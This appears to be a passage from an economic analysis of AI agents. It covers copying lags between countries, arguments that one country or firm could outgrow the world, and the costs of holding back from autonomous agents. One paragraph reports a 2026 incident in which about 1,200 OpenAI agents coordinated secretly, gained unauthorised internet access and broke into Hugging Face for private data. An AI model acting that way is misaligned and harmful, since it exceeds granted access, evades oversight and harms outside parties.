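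Estimating r from these data would require figures on how much computing power and research went into each model, because a larger training run lowers loss even with the same algorithms. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Around March 2026 it may have solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and put unused computing power to work. That would produce a one-time catch-up even if AI had contributed nothing. This explanation fits the timing, but gw does not claim to have proved it.

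Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had similar loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break in loss does not appear in two capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

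### Faster AI without faster economic growth

AI could get better at AI research much faster than it gets better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so AI research can accelerate without economic growth speeding up.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold in one year, tenfold again in the next six months and tenfold again in the three months after that. Suppose also that these three steps add 8, 4 and 2 points to broad capability, because each produces less that is useful outside the laboratory. Broad capability then rises at a steady 8 points a year, even though algorithms improve ever faster. If the pattern continued, broad capability would never gain more than 16 points.

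AI could speed up AI research because algorithms are unusually easy to test. An agent that makes a program run faster can measure the result within minutes and try again. By contrast, it may take years to learn whether an agent's advice on a merger was good, and other factors also affect the result. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect fast progress first in software, games and mathematics, and slower progress in less orderly work. METR's finding that the pace doubled at Anthropic also comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

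Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* contains some evidence of such a split. It found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The paper suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such restrictions. This is only one programming test, so it provides little evidence about how far progress reaches into the rest of the economy.

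A narrow acceleration in AI research might give a firm that uses agents in customer service cheaper agents with few new abilities. Once the agents cost almost nothing to run, further savings would hardly affect the firm's total costs, so the firm would get a one-time productivity gain (a level effect) even while AI research continued to accelerate. An AI laboratory could likewise keep increasing its technical lead without a matching rise in revenue, which would limit how many chips it could buy.

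The split may not last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn a new job from very few examples. That would remove much of the need for quick tests and plentiful data, and progress could then spread to the rest of the economy.

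## Copying by rivals, and whether one country could outgrow the rest

A technology that makes country A grow faster gives it an ever larger lead over country B only if B cannot use the technology too. After a while, B usually can. It can take A's products apart, hire A's workers, read what A publishes or rent A's agents, all of which take less work than making the discoveries again. Once B copies as fast as A invents, both grow at the same rate and A's lead stops growing.

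### A lead measured in years

The copying lag, written τ, is the time a follower needs to reproduce what the leader can do. Suppose A's technology grows at a rate g and B always has the technology that A had τ years earlier. B then grows at g as well, and A stays ahead by a factor of

e^(g·τ)

Suppose country B copies country A's discoveries five years late. If both grow at 2% a year, A is about 11% ahead. If agents then raise A's growth to 20%, B is still copying discoveries from the slow period for the next five years, so A grows 18 percentage points a year faster. After that, B reaches the discoveries of the fast period and grows at 20% too, and A's lead stops widening, with A 2.7 times as advanced as B. The agents have permanently raised the growth rate of both countries, but they have given A only a one-time increase in its lead.

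The table shows A's lead for other combinations, with growth compounded continuously.

| A's growth per year | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 11% |
| 20% | 5% | 22% | 2.7 times B's level |
| 100% | 28% | 2.7 times B's level | 148 times B's level |

The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps analysed a fixed lag of this kind in 1966, in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They also proposed a second model, in which a follower copies faster when there is more to copy. Let L be the leader's technology and F the follower's:

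dF/dt = c·(L − F)

The copying speed, c, is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes per year. Nelson and Phelps expected it to rise with education, because educated people adopt new methods sooner. The follower's growth rate is c·(L/F − 1), which is high when the follower is far behind and falls as it catches up. The gap settles where this rate equals the leader's growth rate, g. The follower's technology, as a fraction of the leader's, is then

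c/(c + g)

With c at 0.2, the follower settles at 91% of the leader's level if the leader grows 2% a year, and at 50% if the leader grows 20%. If the leader speeds up from 2% to 20%, the follower drops from 91% to 77% after one year, 62% after three and 56% after five, then levels off near 50%. If the leader started with a quarter of world output and every other country was a follower, this speed-up would raise its share to 38%, where it would stay even as the leader kept growing 20% a year.

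A copying speed of 0.2 is high for a whole economy, because it implies that a country with half the leader's technology would improve by 20% a year. South Korea, one of the fastest copiers on record, managed 7% a year in Lucas's figures, and it started with far less than half the leader's technology. If the copying speed is 0.05, the follower settles at 71% of the leader's level when the leader grows 2% a year, and at 20% when the leader grows 20% a year.

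The two models give nearly the same result when growth is slow. With 2% growth, a five-year lag and a c of 0.2 both leave B about 9% below A. With 20% growth, the fixed lag leaves B at 37% of A's level, while Nelson and Phelps's second model leaves it at 50%, because the wider gap speeds up copying and shortens the lag from 4.8 years to 3.5. So when growth is very fast, how far B falls behind depends on whether copying speeds up along with invention.

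### How far behind rival AI models are

The copying lag for AI models is a matter of months. Most leading laboratories keep their best models private and sell access to them, while other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The time an open-weight model takes to match a private one roughly measures how long the leaders' abilities stay exclusive.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a private model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, with no clear trend. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own capabilities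 index.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

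These figures depend heavily on the test. On Raschka's index, an open model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o after 71 days. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and found that it took about seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten when they are private. Developers can train for a public test, even by accident, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth. Raschka also notes that laboratories may reach a score privately well before they release a model, and in that case all of these lags are too short.

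Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task the best private models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, and that open models follow 4.4 months later. The private models can then handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can, which is e^(g·τ) written in base 2. Mozilla also estimates that open models have been doubling their task length faster, every 3.9 months. If that continued, the lag would disappear.

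### Why a lag in models is not a lag in output

A country whose models are four months behind may be much further behind in output. Agents need chips to run on, and chips are far harder to copy than software. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the efficiency of AI software triples every year, a four-month lead lets a country do 1.4 times as much AI work with the same chips. Combined with seven times as many chips, that lead would let the United States do about ten times as much AI work as China, and most of the difference would remain if China had the latest models.

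Firms also need time to reorganise around a new technology, and with earlier technologies this took years. At 20% growth, the leader is 7% more productive than a follower four months behind. If the follower's firms take five years longer than the leader's to put the models to use, the leader is 2.7 times as productive. A country with excellent models could therefore fall far behind if its firms adopt them slowly.

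A country that is behind in building models can also be less far behind in output, because it can use models built elsewhere. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) puts the American share of ChatGPT's web traffic at 19%. A German firm that rents an American agent isn't behind in models as long as the supplier keeps selling to it. An older model may also be good enough. According to Mozilla, open and private models can both do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, so a firm with only such tasks would gain little from the newest model.

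### When growth accelerates

If rivals trail the leading country by a fixed number of years, its percentage lead in output stays constant only if the growth rate is constant, and widens every year if growth keeps speeding up.

Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Then dY/dt = k·Y², and output after t years is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

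where Y0 is output at the start. Let k be 0.05, and let A and B be identical except that agents have raised A's output from 1.0 to 1.2, once.

| Years | A's output | B's output | A divided by B | A's growth rate | B's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 9% | 7% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 15% | 10% |
| 15 | 12 | 4 | 3.0 | 60% | 20% |

Here a pure level effect is enough to widen A's lead, even if A doesn't learn faster, win customers or improve its agents more than B does. B follows the same path as A three years and four months later. This delay never changes, but it puts B much further behind when growth is 60% a year than when it is 5%. The formula makes A's output infinite after less than 17 years, so growth has to slow before then. If it slows early, A's lead may stop widening when its output is 1.3 or 1.5 times B's. If growth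 later stops altogether because technology has reached its limits, B eventually catches up.

Whether economies could grow like this depends on how far machines can replace people in production and research. The example also assumes that A and B don't trade with or copy each other.

### The argument that a country could outgrow the world

Tom Davidson uses the same equation in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do both intellectual and physical work. Growth would then accelerate, as in the models of full automation. If one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large. Davidson calls his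 conclusions speculative and tests the argument against four objections.

Countries trade, so a country's growth may depend on the size of its whole trading bloc. Suppose world output starts at 1 and each separate economy's growth rate is 0.1 times its output. If the United States, with a quarter of world output, stopped trading while the other countries formed a bloc, it would grow at 2.5% at first and the bloc at 7.5%. After ten years, the American share would fall to 10%. A country that started with 60% would reach 69% after ten years and 86% after fifteen. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

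This 50% threshold assumes both sides have equally good technology. If A's economy grew three times as fast as a rival bloc of the same size would, a quarter of world output would be enough to keep pace with the other three quarters. How long A could keep this advantage would again depend on how quickly rivals copied its technology.

Davidson thinks the United States could produce more than half of world output because of its lead in AI, or that it and its allies already do. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada alone left. These shares are measured at market exchange rates. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, the American share is about 15% and the bloc's is under 40%. The adjusted figures are arguably the better guide to how many factories and robots a bloc could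 build.

A leader with more than half of world output may still depend on imports. No country makes advanced chips by itself, and to do so the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could threaten to end trade to negotiate favourable terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. If output doubled every week, output would recover from the loss in 11 days.

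But the two sides need not lose the same share of their output. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its output while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would be left with equal output. If output then doubled every year, the country would need 19 months to recover, and the others could be copying it during that time.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Rivals can copy without stealing anything. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, the announcement and one published graph made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train models on the outputs of a model they rent, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

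Trade would spread the technology further. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and American AI is worth most in combination with them. Davidson expects AI companies to compete to advise German workers on how to build robots with German machines. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany, and their output would count towards German GDP. A single American supplier could perhaps charge enough to take most of the profit, but if several suppliers competed, the German firms might keep it.

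To prevent copying, the American government would have to forbid sales that make its own companies richer. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate, or if a bloc of democracies extended today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A China-led bloc could do the same. Otherwise, he expects widespread copying, though he says he is less certain of this than of any other part of the argument.

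The last objection is that a bloc that outgrows the rest could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and partners who foresee this may refuse to start. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, that AI might make binding promises possible, and that some groups would take the risk. Davidson also answers that within a single country, the government can prevent a split. This is persuasive, but it helps only a country that produces more than half of world output by itself.

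Davidson also describes a way to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that led while space industry became feasible could claim far more resources than exist on earth. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, a country with 90% of world output could keep that share even after technology stopped advancing and the others caught up. Its share would grow only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything.

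### Can copying keep up with very fast growth?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made the main argument against relying on copying in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If a leader used AI to advance 100 times faster than normal, its rivals' engineers would still need months or years to take apart a new product and build their own version, which would be obsolete by then. A six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would hold the secrets and few people would know them.

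In the notation used above, Kokotajlo holds τ constant while g rises. With growth at 100 times the usual 2%, a six-month lag gives a lead of e^(2 × 0.5), or 2.7 times, the same as a 50-year lag at 2%. That is a large but not overwhelming gap in output. A 50-year lag matters much more in war, and Kokotajlo's examples are mostly military. An army with 1990 weapons would probably have defeated a much larger one with 1940 weapons.

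Davidson answers that followers will have AI too. Designing a product with clues is easier than designing it from nothing, so if AI speeds up design a hundredfold, it should speed up copying by about as much. In Nelson and Phelps's second model, c then rises along with g. If c stays at ten times g, the follower remains at 91% of the leader's level however fast the leader grows, but if c stays at 0.2 while g rises to 200%, the follower falls to 9%.

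Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepts that during a very rapid acceleration in AI research, the followers' AI, if six months behind, could be too weak to help them copy the leader. But he expects the acceleration to end eventually, and the followers' AI would then be nearly as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed many years to build its robots and factories, the others could catch up. Kokotajlo expects the industrial build-up to overlap with this acceleration and to be so fast that the leader would have most of the world's useful capital before anyone caught up.

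The record of open-weight models slightly favours Davidson. AI progress has sped up since 2024, yet their lag behind the leading models has not grown clearly longer, and it shrank on AISI's cyber tests. Copying has roughly kept pace so far, but followers could rent the leading models and learn from them, and progress was far slower than 100 times normal speed. A leader that stopped selling access could lengthen the lag, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

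Even a country that outgrew the rest might not be able to dominate them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replies that a country with such an economic lead would in time have the technology to disable its rivals' weapons. That is possible but speculative. It would also mean achieving dominance by military means, whereas the appeal of his original argument was that a country could become dominant without aggression.

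### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, for example by being first to automate its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Since AI would by then do nearly all of the world's intellectual work, the company would control nearly all of that work.

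The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital. Davidson values the existing stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build its own before another company matched its AI. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories that can reproduce themselves, with nine months left. If they double every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. But Davidson estimates that such capital would at first double about once a year, so $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. At that rate, reaching $400 trillion would take nearly nine years, even if the rest of the world built nothing.

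He later raised his estimate of the company's chances, because after a period of accelerating research its AI would be much more capable than the first AGI and could design machines that reproduce faster. Unlike a country, a company can refuse any sale that would help rivals copy it. But it would need the cooperation of firms such as ASML, which could demand a large part of the profits or wait a few months and deal with a competitor. Its own government would also have to let it acquire the industrial base of a great power.

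### Britain's lead and how it ended

Davidson thinks the leading country could pass 50% of world output, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now one to three. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to eight to three, the American share would be 73%. The same calculation for China gives two thirds.

The result depends heavily on the dates chosen. Most of those four centuries came before steam-powered factories. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share of world output at about 3% in 1700, 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870. From 1700 to 1870, Britain's output roughly tripled relative to the rest of the world's, and the same increase would take the United States from 25% to just over half. The increase from 1820 to 1870, when industry spread fastest in Britain, would take it to less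 than 40%. A country starting from 3% also has far more room to grow than one starting from 25%, because it can sell to a world many times its size.

Between 1820 and 1870, Britain's economy grew about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, a small gap by the standards of this debate. With the same advantage, the United States would need about 90 years to go from a quarter of world output to half.

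Britain also tried to prevent copying by banning skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater memorized the design of a spinning mill and left for America in 1789, and American and German industry developed partly by using British methods. The United States overtook Britain in total output in the 1870s. By Maddison's estimates, Britain's share of world output fell to about 8% by 1913 and 3% by the end of the twentieth century. Later followers caught up even faster. South Korea's income per head grew faster in the 1960s and 1970s than Britain's ever did while it led, as one would expect if followers grow faster when they have more to copy.

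Copying did not reach every country, though. For more than a century, the countries that industrialised pulled away from those that did not, in what historians call the Great Divergence. China's share of world output fell from about a third in 1820 to about 5% in 1950. A group of countries has therefore outgrown the others before, but no single country has outgrown all the rest.

The Council of Economic Advisers' report takes its title from this episode and asks whether AI could cause a second divergence. It stresses that the United States leads in computing power and in private investment, with $109 billion in 2024 against China's $9 billion. But much of its evidence suggests that the lead is limited. It describes the past 25 years as a period of convergence, in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. It also cites a Microsoft study in which seven countries had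 a model in the top 200, and Israel, the furthest behind of them, trailed the United States by only 11 months.

A report by the Council of Economic Advisers collects estimates of AI's effect on GDP. All but one are for the level of GDP, and these range from about 1% to 45%. Even if the United States alone gained the full 45%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 33% and then stop rising. The remaining estimate comes from a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines do all human work and the economy grows by 45% a year. The report leaves it out of its analysis.

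It also gives an example of how a small difference in growth rates adds up over decades. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, which means its output grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest of the world's. Europe had access to nearly all the same technology throughout, so being able to copy technology doesn't guarantee that a country keeps its share.

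The policy the Council defends would speed up copying. The Council wants American AI to dominate through technology exports, and mentions an agreement under which the European Union will buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Such sales raise American income and may make other countries dependent on American suppliers. But they also give those countries the computing power to run their own agents, and a government trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to withhold that computing power.

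## What an actor that holds back gives up

A country or firm that could copy the leader later may prefer to wait until autonomous agents are safer. Suppose A and B have equal output, and A deploys agents now while B relies on non-agentic AI for another five years. How much output B gives up by waiting depends on whether agents raise output once or raise the growth rate.

If agents raise output by 20% once, B produces 17% less than A while it waits (100 against 120) and catches up when it adopts. If they add five percentage points to annual growth, B produces 22% less than A after five years. Adopting at that point stops the gap from widening but doesn't close it.

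For accelerating growth, suppose A's growth rate starts at 5% and rises in proportion to its output. B follows the same path five years later and falls further behind even after it adopts agents, because growth keeps speeding up. The table shows how far B's output is below A's, counting only the growth that agents cause.

| Years after A adopts | One-time gain of 20% | Differential of 5 points | Accelerating growth |
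|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 (B adopts) | 17%, then 0% | 22% | 25% |
| 10 | 0% | 22% | 33% |
| 15 | 0% | 22% | 50% |
| 18 | 0% | 22% | 71% |

The last two columns assume that B starts from its own level when it adopts. That is realistic if A's lead consists of factories, customers or experience, but not if it comes from a supplier's upgrades, which B can get all at once. Copying also narrows the gap under accelerating growth, since B then trails A by the copying lag instead of the full five years.

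### A fixed cost, a rising cost or a deadline

With a level effect, B loses a fifth of a year's output for each year it waits, and the losses end when it adopts. Over five years it would lose one year's output, or about four months' output if the premium were just under 7%, as in the earlier example of agents and assistants. B might accept such a loss for the sake of safety, or others who benefit from its restraint could compensate it.

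With a growth effect, each extra year of waiting lowers B's output by about 5% in every later year, so compensation would have to continue long after B had adopted agents. If B measures its losses as a share of A's output and gives each year 5% less weight than the year before, it loses the equivalent of about four years of A's output from the five-year wait, compared with nine months under the level effect.

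If growth accelerates, an actor that holds back can face a deadline for adopting agents. Suppose the acceleration ends after 18 years, when A's output is ten times its starting level. B must adopt within two years of A to have at least half of A's output at that point. B may still catch up later if both reach the same technological limits, so missing the deadline does lasting harm only if A uses its lead to do something irreversible, such as disarming B.

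The type of effect also matters for agreements to hold back together. If neither rival deploys agents, neither loses share. Suppose A cheats for two years before B notices and follows. If agents raise output only once, B soon catches up. If they add five percentage points to annual growth, A keeps a lead of about 10%, and if they make growth accelerate, A's lead keeps widening. The stronger the growth effect, the sooner B has to detect cheating.

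In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. Sharing the benefits would compensate those who hold back. He also called the current race locally rational, because a company that refused to deploy a dangerous model would drop out of the competition. According to Fortune (2026), he says companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. If AI agents raised output only once, a company could pause and later rejoin the race, provided its customers and investors waited.

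### Failures reduce the premium

Agents also cause losses, which reduce what B gives up by waiting. If agents raise output by 20% but their failures destroy 5% of that higher output in an average year, the premium is 14% (1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14). B is then 12% behind while it waits, compared with 17% if agents caused no losses.

Permanent damage can outweigh a one-time gain. Suppose agents raise A's output by 20% once, but each year bring a 2% chance of permanently halving it. The risk lowers A's expected output by 1% a year, so after about 18 years its expected output is lower than if it had never used agents.

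The losses may also fall on others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests separately. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information. When outsiders bear such losses, agents can be profitable for A even if A and B together would be better off without them.

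### Which mechanisms need autonomy

B does not lose every source of growth by holding back.

| Mechanism | With non-agentic AI | What autonomy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvesting savings | Works with any cost saving | A larger saving |
| Machines replacing workers | Limited, because people still have to act | Machines that do whole jobs |
| Winning customers | Works with any cost advantage | A larger advantage |
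| Learning from use | Works, as with Cursor's Tab | Records of whole tasks and their results |
| Research in ordinary industries | Works, with people running the experiments | Less waiting between steps |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Works until the staff can't keep up | Research that can outgrow the staff |

Autonomy matters most for replacing workers and speeding up AI research, the two mechanisms most likely to make growth accelerate. For the other mechanisms, it mainly makes an existing gain larger. So if growth never accelerates, B's losses depend largely on how well non-agentic AI can do research.

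### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic system for research, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by estimating probabilities across those theories. The system would have no goals in the outside world and keep no memory from one question to the next.

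Research would then proceed in a cycle. Scientist AI assigns probabilities to competing theories and proposes experiments to tell them apart. People run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again. The system would rank experiments by how much they are likely to teach:

information gain = present uncertainty about the theories − expected uncertainty after the result

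Suppose two theories are equally likely. If they predict opposite results for an experiment, running it shows which is right and yields one bit of information. If they predict the same result, it yields none. There are too many possible experiments to compare one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to favour informative ones, using results that Scientist AI simulates. Scientist AI would also screen out dangerous experiments.

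People who argue that science can advance without agents cite AI that predicts how proteins fold. That is a good precedent for well-defined prediction problems, but weaker evidence for research in which people don't yet know what to predict.

A second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes training an AI predictor on data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and never rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers. The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also describes what the data labelling must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm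 for it.

Neither result establishes how much faster research would go. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads research, expects Scientist AI to help scientists form hypotheses in fields such as medicine and climate change, according to its 2026 statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training it should cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, and that its more structured reasoning might make it more capable. At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, which was enough for small demonstrations, but a full-scale agentic version would need a company, a government or much larger donations. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said critics worry that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Until it exists, an actor that holds back can use only ordinary non-agentic AI.

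Abstaining in this way would also be easy to reverse. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to reach a goal and feeding it the results. B could therefore end its wait quickly, but its rivals would struggle to verify that it was still waiting.

### The argument that agents outperform tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that non-agentic AI, or tool AI, will lose to agents for two reasons. Agents get more done because they don't wait for people, and they become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from.

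Branwen illustrates the first point with high-speed trading. If a person accounts for half the time that each decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose each round of a project takes m hours of AI work, h hours of human approval and w hours of testing. Removing the approval step raises the number of rounds per year by

h / (m + w)

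The table shows this gain when approval takes one hour.

| AI work per round | Tests take 1,000 hours (six weeks) | Tests take six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 91% |
| 6 minutes | 0.1% | 500% |
| Almost none | 0.1% | 1,000% |

Where tests take weeks, as in much of medicine and farming, B loses almost no speed by requiring an hour of human approval in each round of research. In software, A's speed advantage grows as the AI gets faster, because that hour takes up a growing share of each of B's rounds. A's research then speeds up more than B's every year, which looks like a higher growth rate until the time needed for tests limits further gains. B can run many projects in parallel, but someone must spend an hour on every round of each one.

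B could reduce the delay by having people approve only the risky steps, or by replacing those people with a guardrail, an AI system that blocks actions it rates as too dangerous. Bengio plans to use Scientist AI first as such a guardrail. He agreed with Wiblin's estimate that this would roughly double the computing cost, because a company would have to build two models. An actor using guarded agents would keep most of their speed, and its main added expense would be chips.

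Human involvement may also make the results worse. Branwen recounts how chess players first used programs to check their own moves, then chose among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games. Agents in 2024 and 2025 often did better with human help, so most work had not reached the point where people make the results worse. But the benefit of that help tends to shrink as AI improves.

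Branwen's second argument is that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose just to answer questions. It can also do things a tool cannot, such as seek out the data it would learn most from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in human games.

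However, AlphaGo's self-play took place entirely inside a computer. Many of Branwen's other examples, such as choosing training data or deciding how long to work on a problem, don't require unsupervised action in the world either. B could train its AI this way and still leave every real-world decision to people.

Bengio wants a stricter kind of restraint that also avoids reinforcement learning aimed at outcomes in the world, because such training can give a system goals that nobody chose. He answers Branwen's point about data by noting that Scientist AI could learn from records of what other agents did and could estimate which new experiments would be informative. But reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, so B could give up much more under the strict version than by only requiring human approval. Bengio expects no loss of capability and plans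 experiments to test this.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on AI risk, points out that laboratories also build agents because users want them. This demand explains why firms adopt agents, but it does not show whether the advantage compounds.

### How much research depends on unsupervised action

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By comparison, AI led 26% of research and development in August with only high-level supervision. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that people were still closely directing much of the work AI took part in.

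The same paper reports that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. B could use these predictions as advice, without agents. In another case, AI working autonomously found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, so unsupervised agents can also waste effort.

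A system called The AI Scientist has carried out the whole research process without people, from idea to finished paper. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that one of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. One accepted workshop paper shows that unsupervised research is possible, but not how much faster it is than supervised research.

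An actor that holds back could give up far more in future AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of these researchers. Such companies employ thousands of researchers, so each would have to supervise about a thousand AI colleagues, with less than half a minute for each in an eight-hour day.

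In ordinary industries, the loss may be small even if agents are clearly better. Suppose agents double a country's research effort while non-agentic AI raises it by 60%. Under Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, the country with agents ends up only about 7% more productive than the one without. If Romer is right that research effort determines the growth rate, and growth was 1.5% before AI, the country with agents instead grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster. So a country that abstains from autonomy gives up mainly a one-time gain in output if non-agentic AI captures most of the research gains and ideas do get harder to find.

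### Keeping influence by copying a rival's strategy

B may care more about its long-run influence than about its output. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) considers whether people could keep their influence alongside AI systems with opposing goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that works about as well. Christiano is concerned with flexible influence, such as money or computing power, that people can later use for whatever they want. If the assumption holds, a group that starts with half of all resources can expect to keep about half.

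Copying a rival that uses agents would mean using them too, so this is not an argument for abstaining from agents. Christiano has in mind AI that makes money for people while keeping them in control of the company and its profits. His assumption supports autonomy under human control, as long as that control does not slow growth.

Even a small reduction in growth would eventually matter. If human control lowers B's output by 5% once, B's share of the two rivals' combined output falls from 50% to 48.7% and stays there. If control instead lowers B's annual growth rate by half a percentage point, B's share is almost the same as in the first case after a decade, but falls to 38% after a century and 8% after five centuries.

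Christiano argued in his post that a one-time advantage for hostile AI, for example from caring more about the long term, would not change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected in the comments that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value. Both are right, because a single loss of influence could be enormous even if influence did not keep eroding afterward.

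Dai's other, more damaging objection is that there is a basic conflict between human control and competitiveness. An AI that defers to people also defers to their mistakes, and people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. This handicap could grow as strategies become more complex.

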